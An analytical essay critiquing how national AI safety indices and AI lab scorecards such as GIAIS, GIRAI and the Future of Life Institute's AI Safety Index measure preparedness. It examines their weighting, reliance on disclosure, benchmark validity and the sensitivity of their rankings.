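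The best defence of counting institutions is that it was a reasonable first step. In February 2025 most countries had no body responsible for AI safety, and a country without one is unlikely to test frontier models well. Whether an institution exists is also easy to check and hard to dispute, at least for someone who reads its founding document. This argument weakens as more countries set up institutions, because the indicator is then less useful for telling them apart.

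In the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues give a country 100 points for having a national AI strategy and 0 for having none. By 2025 all 40 countries had one, so the indicator no longer distinguished between them. Another yes-or-no indicator measures whether the strategy contains measurable targets or specific, practical plans, which is more informative but still covers only the contents of a document.

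Indicators of this kind sometimes reflect a real change of policy. The United States fell from first to second in the 2025 AGILE Index, behind China, and the main reason Zeng and colleagues give is the repeal of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on safe AI. The indicator tracks whether such a document exists, so it would not have changed if the government had kept the order but stopped enforcing it.

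### Laws, signatures and letter grades

The governance instruments pillar of GIAIS is supposed to assess the "completeness and effectiveness" of laws and policies. Its appendix names laws or bills from 14 countries, all general measures on cybersecurity, cybercrime, online safety or information. They include China's Cybersecurity Law, Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law and a US Senate bill introduced in 2015. Several are bills, which may never have become law. The compilers acknowledge that most of these laws focus on cybersecurity and information security, and that laws specifically about AI safety are scarce.

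The list's biggest omission is the European Union's AI Act, which had been in force for six months when GIAIS appeared. Germany gets credit for an information security law, but Italy, Spain, Ireland and seven other EU members in the sample have no instrument on the list. A country could therefore score higher with a law against hacking than with the AI Act. The main text includes New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

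For international participation, the compilers counted how many of ten activities each country took part in. The United States took part in all ten, Canada and the United Kingdom in nine, and China in seven. Argentina, Denmark, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand took part in none.

These activities differ widely. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Two of the ten concern military AI, and three are meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which mainly bring together scientists. Another is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that individual researchers and executives signed. That statement is the only item counted for ten countries, including Norway, Sweden, Russia and South Africa, although their governments did not sign it.

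Signatures carry some information. A government that joins a declaration has at least assigned someone to the subject, and officials who attend meetings may learn whom to call in an emergency. But a government can sign without intending to do anything, and the list of signatories depends partly on whom the organisers invited. It would be more useful to know which signatories had kept their promises.

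The existential safety pillar has the opposite problem, because hardly any country earns points on it. The compilers looked for government strategies against existential risks from AI and found none in any country. Every country therefore gets 0 on 60% of the pillar, which lowers each total by up to ten points but does not affect the ranking. This may still be the most important finding in the index, because it shows that all 40 countries lacked something the compilers considered necessary, while most of the scores show how a country compares with the other 39.

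The other 40% comes from grades that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute gave companies in 2024. The United States was scored on Anthropic's D+, OpenAI's D− and the Fs given to xAI and Meta, the United Kingdom on Google DeepMind's D, and China on Zhipu AI's F. The remaining 37 countries had no graded company, so they could not score on this part whatever their governments did. A country whose companies build no frontier models also arguably has less need to score on it.

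DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to Google, an American company. Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but GIAIS shows no British participation in them. The index therefore treats Google as American in its participation pillar but DeepMind as British in the next.

The compilers do not explain how they turned letters into points. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 and a D is worth 1.0. DeepMind's D would then earn 23% of the maximum, or about 9 points on the pillar and, if all pillars weigh the same, 1.6 on the British total. Without those 1.6 points, the United Kingdom would have 73.0 and still be second, ahead of China with 72.7. If the compilers averaged the grades of each country's companies, the United States would score half as much as the United Kingdom on this part, even though it has the company with the best grade, because Meta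 and xAI lower its average.

Newer grades would change little. In July 2026, Anthropic and DeepMind had the same grades for existential safety as in 2024, OpenAI had risen to a D+, and the other six companies each had an F.

### Research, and a misread percentage

The research pillar counts papers and patents that match a list of safety keywords, which the compilers drew up using the *International AI Safety Report* and the language model DeepSeek-R1. The keywords cover privacy, bias and the security of physical systems as well as the alignment and control of advanced AI. GIAIS counts 9,521 such papers from China and 9,319 from the United States, together well over half the total for all 40 countries. Germany is third with 1,816.

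A large research community gives a government experts to hire, so research counts are some evidence of a country's resources. But published research is available to everyone. A Peruvian regulator can read a Chinese paper on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) as easily as a Chinese regulator can, and neither regulator is required to act on it.

Zeng's foreword describes GIAIS as a tool to help countries recognise their deficiencies, not to sort them, but Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reported it as a league table. The article also misreported a figure from this pillar, stating that Saudi Arabia had contributed 8.3% of all AI safety research worldwide. In the index, 8.3% is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that concern safety. Its 217 safety papers are 0.7% of the total for the 40 countries.

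### How much of the other indices concerns safety

Safety accounts for little of the score in each of the three other main country indices. This is not a flaw, since they do not claim to measure safety preparedness, but it matters to readers who use them as safety rankings.

| Index | Stated aim | Part most relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | Show how far governments can harness AI for the public | Part of Resilience, one of six pillars |
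| IMF | Measure conditions for smooth adoption of AI | Legal frameworks, 25%, not specific to AI safety |
| GIRAI, 2026 edition | Document rights-based governance of AI | Safety and Security policy, 3%; whole Trust and Safety dimension, 20% |

Iida and colleagues, who compile the Oxford Insights index, added safety-related content in 2025. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new edition also assesses how it manages AI's harms, on the grounds that good outcomes from AI are not inevitable. Its 69 indicators fall into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Resilience covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI as well as risks to national security. Governance covers principles and rules that protect people's rights, and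 some of those protections would also help with safety.

The 2025 total is not a plain average of the six pillar scores, so Resilience may not make up exactly a sixth of it. The 2024 edition had only three pillars and weighted them equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. For 2025, Credit Libanais reports Lebanon's six pillar scores, which range from 18.65 for public sector adoption to 42.00 for policy capacity. They average 33.56, but Lebanon's published total is 34.38. The pillars therefore either have unequal weights or go through some further step. In any case, safety is only a fraction of one pillar, so a country could do very badly on it and still rank highly.

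Iida and colleagues rank China 8th, up from 23rd in 2024, but think a complete picture would probably put it higher, because outsiders have little access to information about government projects and the use of AI there. Researchers can count only what they can document, and safety work is especially likely to go uncounted because governments have good reasons to keep some of their testing and emergency plans secret.

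The IMF index has the least to do with safety. IMF economists average four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. Even the legal dimension covers little AI law. According to a presentation at an IMF statistical forum, the part on regulation and ethics relies mainly on surveys of perceptions and does not record the laws that countries have. A government could pass a strict AI safety act without directly affecting its score. Perceptions have some value, because people who deal with a legal system may know whether it enforces its laws. But their answers concern the legal system in general, and a country with excellent courts may have no one who understands AI.

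### How GIRAI tries to look beyond paper

Adeleke and colleagues say GIRAI is meant "not only to rank countries" but also to provide structured evidence about their strengths and weaknesses. More than 160 local researchers, reviewers and coordinators worked on the 2026 edition, which assessed 376 policy frameworks and 828 government initiatives.

Because the compilers publish all their weights, one can calculate how much safety counts. Trust and Safety is one of five equally weighted dimensions. Policy makes up 60% of it and consists of four indicators, one of which is Safety and Security. That indicator's share of the total is therefore

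0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 3%

The other three policy indicators in the dimension cover access to redress, impact assessments, and misinformation and violence that AI facilitates. Adding impact assessments (3%) and the country's general cybersecurity (1.2%) to Safety and Security (3%) gives a combined weight of 7.2%. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources also has a weight of 3%, which makes sense in an index that includes sustainability in its definition of responsible AI but would not in an index of preparedness for accidents.

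GIRAI is more useful as an example of how to measure what governments do about their policies. The first edition mainly checked whether a framework existed and whether it was binding. In the 2026 edition, each policy indicator has up to 22 points before normalisation:

- up to 12 points for the type of document and its legal force, with 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft
- up to 4 points for its scope, consultation with stakeholders, coverage of the topic and provisions for putting it into practice
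- 2 points for each government initiative, such as a programme or institution, up to a maximum of 6

Evidence of activity can supply 27% of the score, which improves on counting documents alone, although documents still supply most of it. A framework with full marks and no initiatives gets 16 points out of 22, or 73 on the common scale. A guideline with full marks and three initiatives gets 15, or 68. A country that has done nothing about its strong law therefore scores higher than one that has acted on a modest guideline.

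The details of a framework that are most informative about capacity have very little effect on the score. Researchers check whether a strategy names a responsible body and includes an implementation plan, a budget and monitoring arrangements, but these four answers together are worth 1 point out of 22. The initiatives score is a count, so three small pilot projects earn as much as three well-funded agencies.

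Adding a second framework on a topic can also lower a country's score under this formula, because Adeleke and colleagues average the two frameworks' scores. A country with a law worth 16 points that also issues a guideline worth 9 would fall to 12.5, unless new initiatives made up the difference. Using the higher of the two scores would avoid this problem.

GIRAI is unusual in also lowering countries' scores for certain uses of AI by their governments. The compilers looked for documented cases in seven categories, including biometric surveillance, social scoring, misuse in law enforcement, and AI weapons, and found them in 35 countries. They multiply a country's final score by 0.96 for one case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three, and 0.90 for four or more.

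Each additional case therefore lowers a country's score by less than the one before it, and a fifth would not lower it at all, though no country in the data has more than four. The deduction does not depend on severity. Researchers record at most one case per category, so ten illegal facial recognition systems lower a government's score no more than one does. The largest possible deduction is 10%, which seems small for practices that the compilers call incompatible with a government's obligations to its people.

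Even so, the penalty covers harm by the government itself, which GIAIS does not measure. GIRAI took its categories from the EU AI Act's classification of unacceptable uses. *Libertad vs. seguridad*, Riquert's legal analysis of Argentina's UIAAS, likewise compares the unit's functions with the practices that the Act prohibits. If a government used such a unit for unlawful surveillance and someone documented it, the unit would lower the government's GIRAI score despite having raised its GIAIS score.

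## What scorecards of AI labs count

People compiling a national index can read laws and check whether an institution exists, but a lab's most important safety work happens inside a private company, which largely decides how much of it outsiders see. Several groups still grade labs, including the Future of Life Institute, which has published its AI Safety Index four times since November 2024.

### From evidence to a grade

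For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. They drew on technical documents, policies, research papers, news reports and test results, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside reviewers.

The reviewers graded whole domains rather than single indicators, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most. Because the standards were absolute, all nine companies could in principle have earned an A. The institute converted the letter grades to points, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

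| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
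| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down to letter grades. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although one passage in the institute's report gives it a C+. An F can therefore mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's letter grades are slightly worse than Alibaba's, yet its total score is 0.01 higher, and readers can't tell why from the published grades. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

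Letting experts choose the weights is useful because they can react to evidence that a formula would dilute. xAI's model matched or beat Google DeepMind's published averages on all four sets of safety tests in the index, but the reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms and Google DeepMind a C. They cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual abuse images of children on a large scale.

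Nobody can work out the effective weights or compare editions with confidence. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the panel gained a member, and the institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. Over the same period, xAI stopped answering the survey and fell from fourth place to seventh. Nobody can tell how much of that fall came from worse conduct rather than changes in the measure.

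### What the 37 indicators measure

The institute groups its indicators by topic, but for judging preparedness it is more useful to group them by whether they record a company's disclosures, its promises, its actions, or the results.

| Kind | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 8 | Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests; openness of whistleblowing policy; system prompts (standing instructions to a model); specifications of intended model behaviour; reports to the G7; answering the institute's survey; incident reporting; public communication about extreme risks |
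| Commitments | 10 | Four parts of the company's safety framework; strategy for existential safety; legal structure; quality of whistleblowing policy; EU code of practice; Frontier AI Safety Commitments; Superintelligence Statement |
| Practices | 13 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; experiments on how much a model helps people do harm; independent review; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws; protecting safeguards from modification; watermarking; privacy; military use; internal monitoring and control; safety research; support for outside research; lobbying and other policy work |
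| Observed results | 6 | Four sets of safety tests; major incidents; whistleblowing record |

A few of these could be classified differently, such as incident reporting, which covers both promises and a track record. But under any reasonable classification, only a small minority measure observed results.

Commitments count for more of the grade than their number suggests, because one domain consists entirely of the four parts of a safety framework, a company's published plan for recognising and responding to dangerous capabilities in its models. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, disclosures and commitments would make up 51% of the overall grade and observed results 13%.

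Even the practice indicators depend heavily on disclosure. The evidence on Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical risks includes attempts by nine biology and two chemistry experts to get dangerous help from the model. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the entry on these risks is "Not Mentioned", and all three got an F for risk assessment. They may have run no such tests, or run them and published nothing.

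The commitment indicators are easier to check, but a company can sign a commitment without keeping it. Seven of the nine companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, agreeing to publish a safety framework, but two of the seven, Mistral and Z.ai, have not published one. The institute lists only Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and in Anthropic's case it cites the company's own survey answer. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign, yet Meta finished fourth and Mistral last.

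### Scoring companies on the institute's own projects

One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Answering can help a company twice, because the answers also serve as evidence for other indicators. The institute publishes the responses, and a company willing to answer detailed questions in public is arguably easier to hold to account. But it rewards cooperation only with the institute, so a company that told a regulator everything and ignored the survey would get no credit on this indicator.

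Another indicator, which is harder to defend, records whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely, and strong public support. The institute launched the statement itself, according to its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) also named the institute as the organiser. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed the statement.

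A lab's willingness to stop is relevant to safety, so it belongs in the index. But the indicator rewards agreement with a particular policy that the institute campaigns for. Whether a lab signs the statement or opposes the ban need not reflect how good its safeguards are.

Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign. Z.ai also answered the survey, and Alibaba did neither. With equal weights inside the domain, each indicator could add up to 0.07 points to the overall score, seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba. Z.ai's fifth place may therefore depend on its support for the institute's own projects. Neither indicator could affect the larger gaps, such as that between Google DeepMind and Meta.

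### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The index uses four collections of safety benchmarks, and their results are the only part of its evidence that outsiders can produce in the same way for many companies.

HELM Safety combines five tests, covering resistance to harmful requests, social bias and needless refusals. AIR-Bench checks whether a model refuses 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, includes tests of lying under pressure and harmful behaviour in text-based games. Meta's current model had no results on any of them.

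| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

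Mistral is last on all four, but the leader changes: Alibaba on HELM Safety, Z.ai on AIR-Bench, and Anthropic on the other two.

A safety benchmark may measure how capable a model is rather than how safe it is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

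A company could therefore raise such "alignment" scores just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The index's safety benchmarks include neither MT-Bench nor Chatbot Arena, and the institute cites this research as a reason for including the CAIS tests, which it says have a low correlation with general capability. Several of the researchers work at CAIS. Choosing tests this way is sensible, but a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

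Later work raises doubts about what some benchmarks measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models to test convergent validity. Safety benchmarks supposedly on the same subject often agreed only weakly. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several different things, in which case no single test can represent them all.

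One of their examples is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias and one of the five parts of HELM Safety. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Including BBQ also affects the index. Mistral scored 0.14 on it, below what random guessing among the three options would score, which suggests a problem with the format of the answers. Without BBQ, Mistral's HELM Safety average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80 and Z.ai's would fall from 0.81 to about 0.77, so Mistral would no longer be last.

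The institute's figures for Google DeepMind also look wrong. Its report gives the company's model 0.00 on BBQ and an average of 0.87 for HELM Safety, but 0.87 is the average of the other four tests. Including the zero would give 0.70. On AIR-Bench, the printed average of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores, which run from 0.81 to 0.85.

The way researchers score a benchmark can matter as much as its content. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. Among 20 models, balanced accuracy, which counts success on safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. Small samples can also mislead, which is a concern for the index because it compares only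 eight labs. In the same audit's first group of seven models, those that correctly identified more of the harmless records tended to do worse on a test of refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found shortcomings across the field, including weak links between what the tests measure and real-world risk. Dropping benchmarks from the index would still be a mistake. They are among the few indicators that don't require taking a company's word, and a model that fails them badly probably does have a problem. The institute recommends treating benchmark performance as a minimum standard.

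### When a company publishes nothing

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It also says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It chose its indicators partly according to where it could find meaningful differences between companies, and it acknowledges that this may undervalue things like safety culture, which matter a great deal but leave few documents behind.

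The governance grades show how hard it is to interpret missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. Meta got a D+, even though reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. A company that has a policy but a bad record can therefore score higher than one with no known policy or record.

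Rewarding disclosure makes sense because other labs can learn from published tests and outsiders can find mistakes in them. A company with strong safeguards also has a strong incentive to mention them, so silence from a large company is some evidence of weak practice. That evidence is weaker in a country where companies answer mainly to the state. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, whereas voluntary public commitments are more common in the United States. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law.

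For example, OpenAI got a B− for information sharing and DeepSeek a D−, but these grades do not show which government would hear about a serious accident sooner. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, though California law requires developers like it to report critical ones within 15 days. DeepSeek's legal duty to report covers unlawful content, not catastrophic accidents. OpenAI's higher grade is still defensible because it publishes far more overall, including regular reports on people misusing its models.

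### Mistral's objection

Mistral's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. The company told Axios that the index penalises this approach. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports a similar complaint, that the framework doesn't suit how Mistral develops AI.

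One indicator in the index counts against open weights. It concerns fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour and can remove its safeguards. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of their best models with no protection against this. But the indicator is one of nine in its domain. With equal weighting, full marks on it would add at most 0.08 to Mistral's score of 0.33, which would still be below DeepSeek's 0.47. The privacy indicator counts in favour of open weights, because customers can run such models on their own computers.

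Most of what Mistral lacks does not depend on whether its model weights are open. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release and answer a survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and received no answer.

Tegmark has not replied directly to the point about open weights, but he and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, discussed it in an interview with Krishan (2026), *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The top four companies are all American and keep their best models closed. Tegmark and Nong both warned against concluding too much from this, because xAI is also American and closed but scored about the same as DeepSeek, which is open. Tegmark said the top three might be ahead because they are American or because they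 are the richest and most experienced, but he declined to guess which.

Mistral's argument is stronger as a point about how to judge safety. A closed lab can watch for misuse and switch off an account, so an open lab will earn less credit on an index built around such controls. But the risks do differ, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight developer. Outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, but they can't repair the copies already in use.

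### Scorecards with a narrower subject

Some other scorecards avoid part of the difficulty by measuring less. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, ranks companies only on their published safety frameworks, and last updated its ranking in July 2026. Its criteria cover whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds, plans safeguards and gives someone clear responsibility. The institute uses these criteria and SaferAI's evidence in its own domain on safety frameworks, but its own reviewers assign the grades.

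A framework suits a scorecard because anyone can read all of it. Close reading can also reveal weaknesses that matter in a crisis. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind does not make clear who has authority to decide on safety concerns. Frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model had crossed one. But a ranking of frameworks can't show whether companies follow them.

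AI Lab Watch, by Zach Stein-Perlman, has the broader aim of evaluating what labs do to avert catastrophic risks. Its last update was in September 2025. The institute still uses the scorecard's list of the labs' safety research, but had to add newer papers and missing companies. A scorecard that depends on one person's work can go out of date quickly when labs release new models every few months.

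The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on what they disclose. CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, for example, gives Mistral 0 for web crawling because the company does not name the crawler that gathers its training data or explain how website owners can opt out. Giving no credit for undisclosed information is fair in a transparency index, but the resulting score does not measure safety, since a developer could earn full marks by describing a reckless practice in detail.

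### Internal use and security

A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. An unreleased model may already be able to do damage, and thieves may want to steal it. The institute's indicator for dangerous-capability tests still focuses on public releases, because companies disclose too little about internal use.

OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use. It said testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers rightly treated this as a weakness, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before such use begins. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided specific criticism by not answering the question, so on this indicator a company can fare worse by disclosing its practices than by staying silent.

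The index sometimes assesses a model that is not the lab's strongest. The institute assessed Anthropic mainly on Claude Opus 4.7, but in April 2026 Anthropic had given a more capable model, Mythos, to a few trusted organisations. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos at designing biological sequences and at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. We can therefore learn little from the public model's results about how well Anthropic could control the more dangerous one.

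Security is even harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models' weights from theft, and looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. A lab could test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's computers and still defend its own poorly. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for linking its safety framework to security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation, but this commitment doesn't show that the company meets those levels.

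Outsiders otherwise depend on survey answers, whistleblowers, journalists and legally required company reports. Meta promises to give authorities summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may help regulators but not people compiling a public index. California and New York define a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, so a theft that had not yet hurt anyone would not qualify under that part of the definition.

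## Recalculating the rankings under other assumptions

An uncertainty analysis recalculates an index many times, with a different set of reasonable choices each time, and records each country's rank interval, from its best place to its worst. Readers can use this interval to judge how far to trust a rank. A sensitivity analysis then tests which choice causes the ranks to move, for example by changing only the weights. Readers would have to agree on that choice to settle a country's rank.

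Rank intervals come from a list of alternative versions of the index that somebody chose, so they can't be read like pollsters' confidence intervals, which come from random sampling. If one country ranks ahead of another in ten of 15 versions, that doesn't mean it has a two-thirds chance of being better prepared. Each interval also describes only one country. Two countries with overlapping intervals may keep the same order in every version because their ranks rise and fall together, so comparing them requires checking each version.

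### GIRAI's 47 alternative rankings

GIRAI's compilers published a detailed analysis of this kind with their 2026 edition. Adeleke and colleagues call it a pre-audit, and it used an adapted version of an auditing tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covered all 135 countries and produced 47 alternative rankings:

- 42 combined seven ways of normalising the indicators, three sets of weights (GIRAI's own, equal and random) and two ways of averaging the pillars (arithmetic and geometric).
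- Four ignored the size of the scores and used only each country's rank on each indicator. Two of these were Borda counts.
- One applied the Copeland rule to the pillars.

Changing the normalisation affected the ranks least. Changing the weights affected them more, and equal weights moved countries further than random ones did, because the random weights stayed within a set range closer to GIRAI's own. Methods that use only the order of countries moved the ranks further still, and geometric averaging with equal weights moved them the most.

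Geometric averaging is harsh here because it penalises uneven scores, and many countries have zeros for policies they have not yet adopted. To avoid multiplying by zero, the pre-audit added 50 points to every pillar score, took the geometric mean and subtracted 50 again, which also softened the penalty. The invented country with pillar scores of 90, 90 and 10 would get 55.6 this way, compared with 43.3 under an ordinary geometric mean and 63.3 under an arithmetic one.

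Adeleke and colleagues summarise how far countries move in the rankings only for linear models, in which normalisation shifts or stretches an indicator's scale but preserves the relative gaps between scores. In these models, 32.6% of countries move five places or fewer and 65.2% move ten or fewer. About a third of the 135 countries therefore move more than ten places even under these milder changes.

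The published intervals come from 15 versions, which combine five linear normalisations with the three sets of weights and always use an arithmetic average. The compilers then dropped each country's best and worst rank, leaving 13 ranks per country. The intervals exclude the other 32 versions, including every geometric one. The two percentages also seem to describe the trimmed intervals, since the widths in the published table give almost the same shares (45 and 89 countries). Without the trimming, more countries would probably move by over ten places.

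| Country | Published rank | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 | 0 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8–23 | 15 |
| Estonia | 10 | 5–20 | 15 |
| Israel | 41 | 28–52 | 24 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 | 32 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 | 23 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 | 31 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 | 31 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 | 29 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 | 0 |

Norway came first in at least 14 of the 15 versions, so its lead does not depend on the weights or the linear scale. The compilers point out that the ranks are also fairly stable at the bottom. The middle ranks are much less certain. Of the 45 countries ranked 46th to 90th, 23 have intervals wider than ten places, compared with 13 of the top 45 and ten of the bottom 45.

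Within its interval, China could rise by two places from its published rank or fall by 30, and at least two of the 15 versions put it 72nd or lower. South Africa could rise by 29 places but fall by only two. The most likely reason is that GIRAI gives government policy 60% of the weight, compared with a third under equal weights. A country whose policies are much stronger than its civil society engagement and general conditions therefore does much better under GIRAI's scheme than under equal weights. The think tank that compiles GIRAI is based in South Africa, so the weights do not appear to have been chosen to favour its own country.

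The pre-audit also removed one indicator at a time from the responsible AI index. Leaving out the share of electricity from low-carbon sources changed the ranking most, with a combined shift of 34 places, although this indicator does not measure anything about AI. The next largest shifts came from leaving out cultural and linguistic diversity (30) and access to redress (24).

### Whether the sensitivity is a weakness

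Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights and aggregation rule has an important effect on some countries, particularly those in the middle of the ranking, but they argue that this "should not be perceived as a weakness of the index". They say that data on civil society are harder to collect and compare than data on policy, so a low weight is prudent until the data improve. They also say that most countries have large gaps because governments have only recently begun to regulate AI, and that a geometric average would lower these countries' scores so much that it would hide their early progress.

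The first reason is a good defence of the 10% weight. Giving unreliable data a third of the total could make the ranking worse, so the equal-weight versions may be better treated as a stress test than as serious alternatives. But the compilers, to their credit, include equal weights in their intervals, and the intervals are still wide. Giving less weight to unreliable data also makes a country's rank depend partly on which subjects have good data, and readers who see only the rank won't know that.

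The second reason is weaker. GIRAI is meant to show how countries are progressing, and an arithmetic average suits that purpose because each new policy raises the score. It is much less suitable for a reader who wants to know whether a country could handle a serious accident, since a zero may then be the most important number in the table. The compilers also justify leaving out the geometric versions because GIRAI itself uses arithmetic averages. That reasoning is circular, since an uncertainty analysis is meant to show how the results would have changed if the builder had chosen differently.

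The pre-audit is still a strength of GIRAI compared with its rivals. GIAIS does not state its pillar weights, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise for it. A fair reading of the GIRAI results is that Norway is ahead of Chile and Chile ahead of Chad, but that the difference between 42nd and 60th place means very little.

### Random weights in the Tortoise index

Another way to test an index is to avoid relying on any one set of weights. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tried this on the 2023 Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company. That index ranks 62 countries on their capacity to develop and use AI, not on safety, and it is far too old to show who leads now. It is still useful for testing the method because Tortoise published the data.

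Tortoise's index has seven weighted pillars: research (26%), commercial ventures (24%), talent (15%), development (14%), infrastructure (11%), operating environment (6%) and government strategy (4%). Tortoise based these weights partly on how complete the data were. Campello and colleagues found that moving one percentage point from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea, ranked 5th and 6th, swap places.

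In effect, they then drew the weights at random thousands of times and counted how often each country took each rank. This gives each country a probability for every rank, although the probability refers to the random weights and not to the country's real ability. To turn the results into one ranking, they put one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws. They ran the simulation once with completely random weights and once with random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research always counting most and government strategy least.

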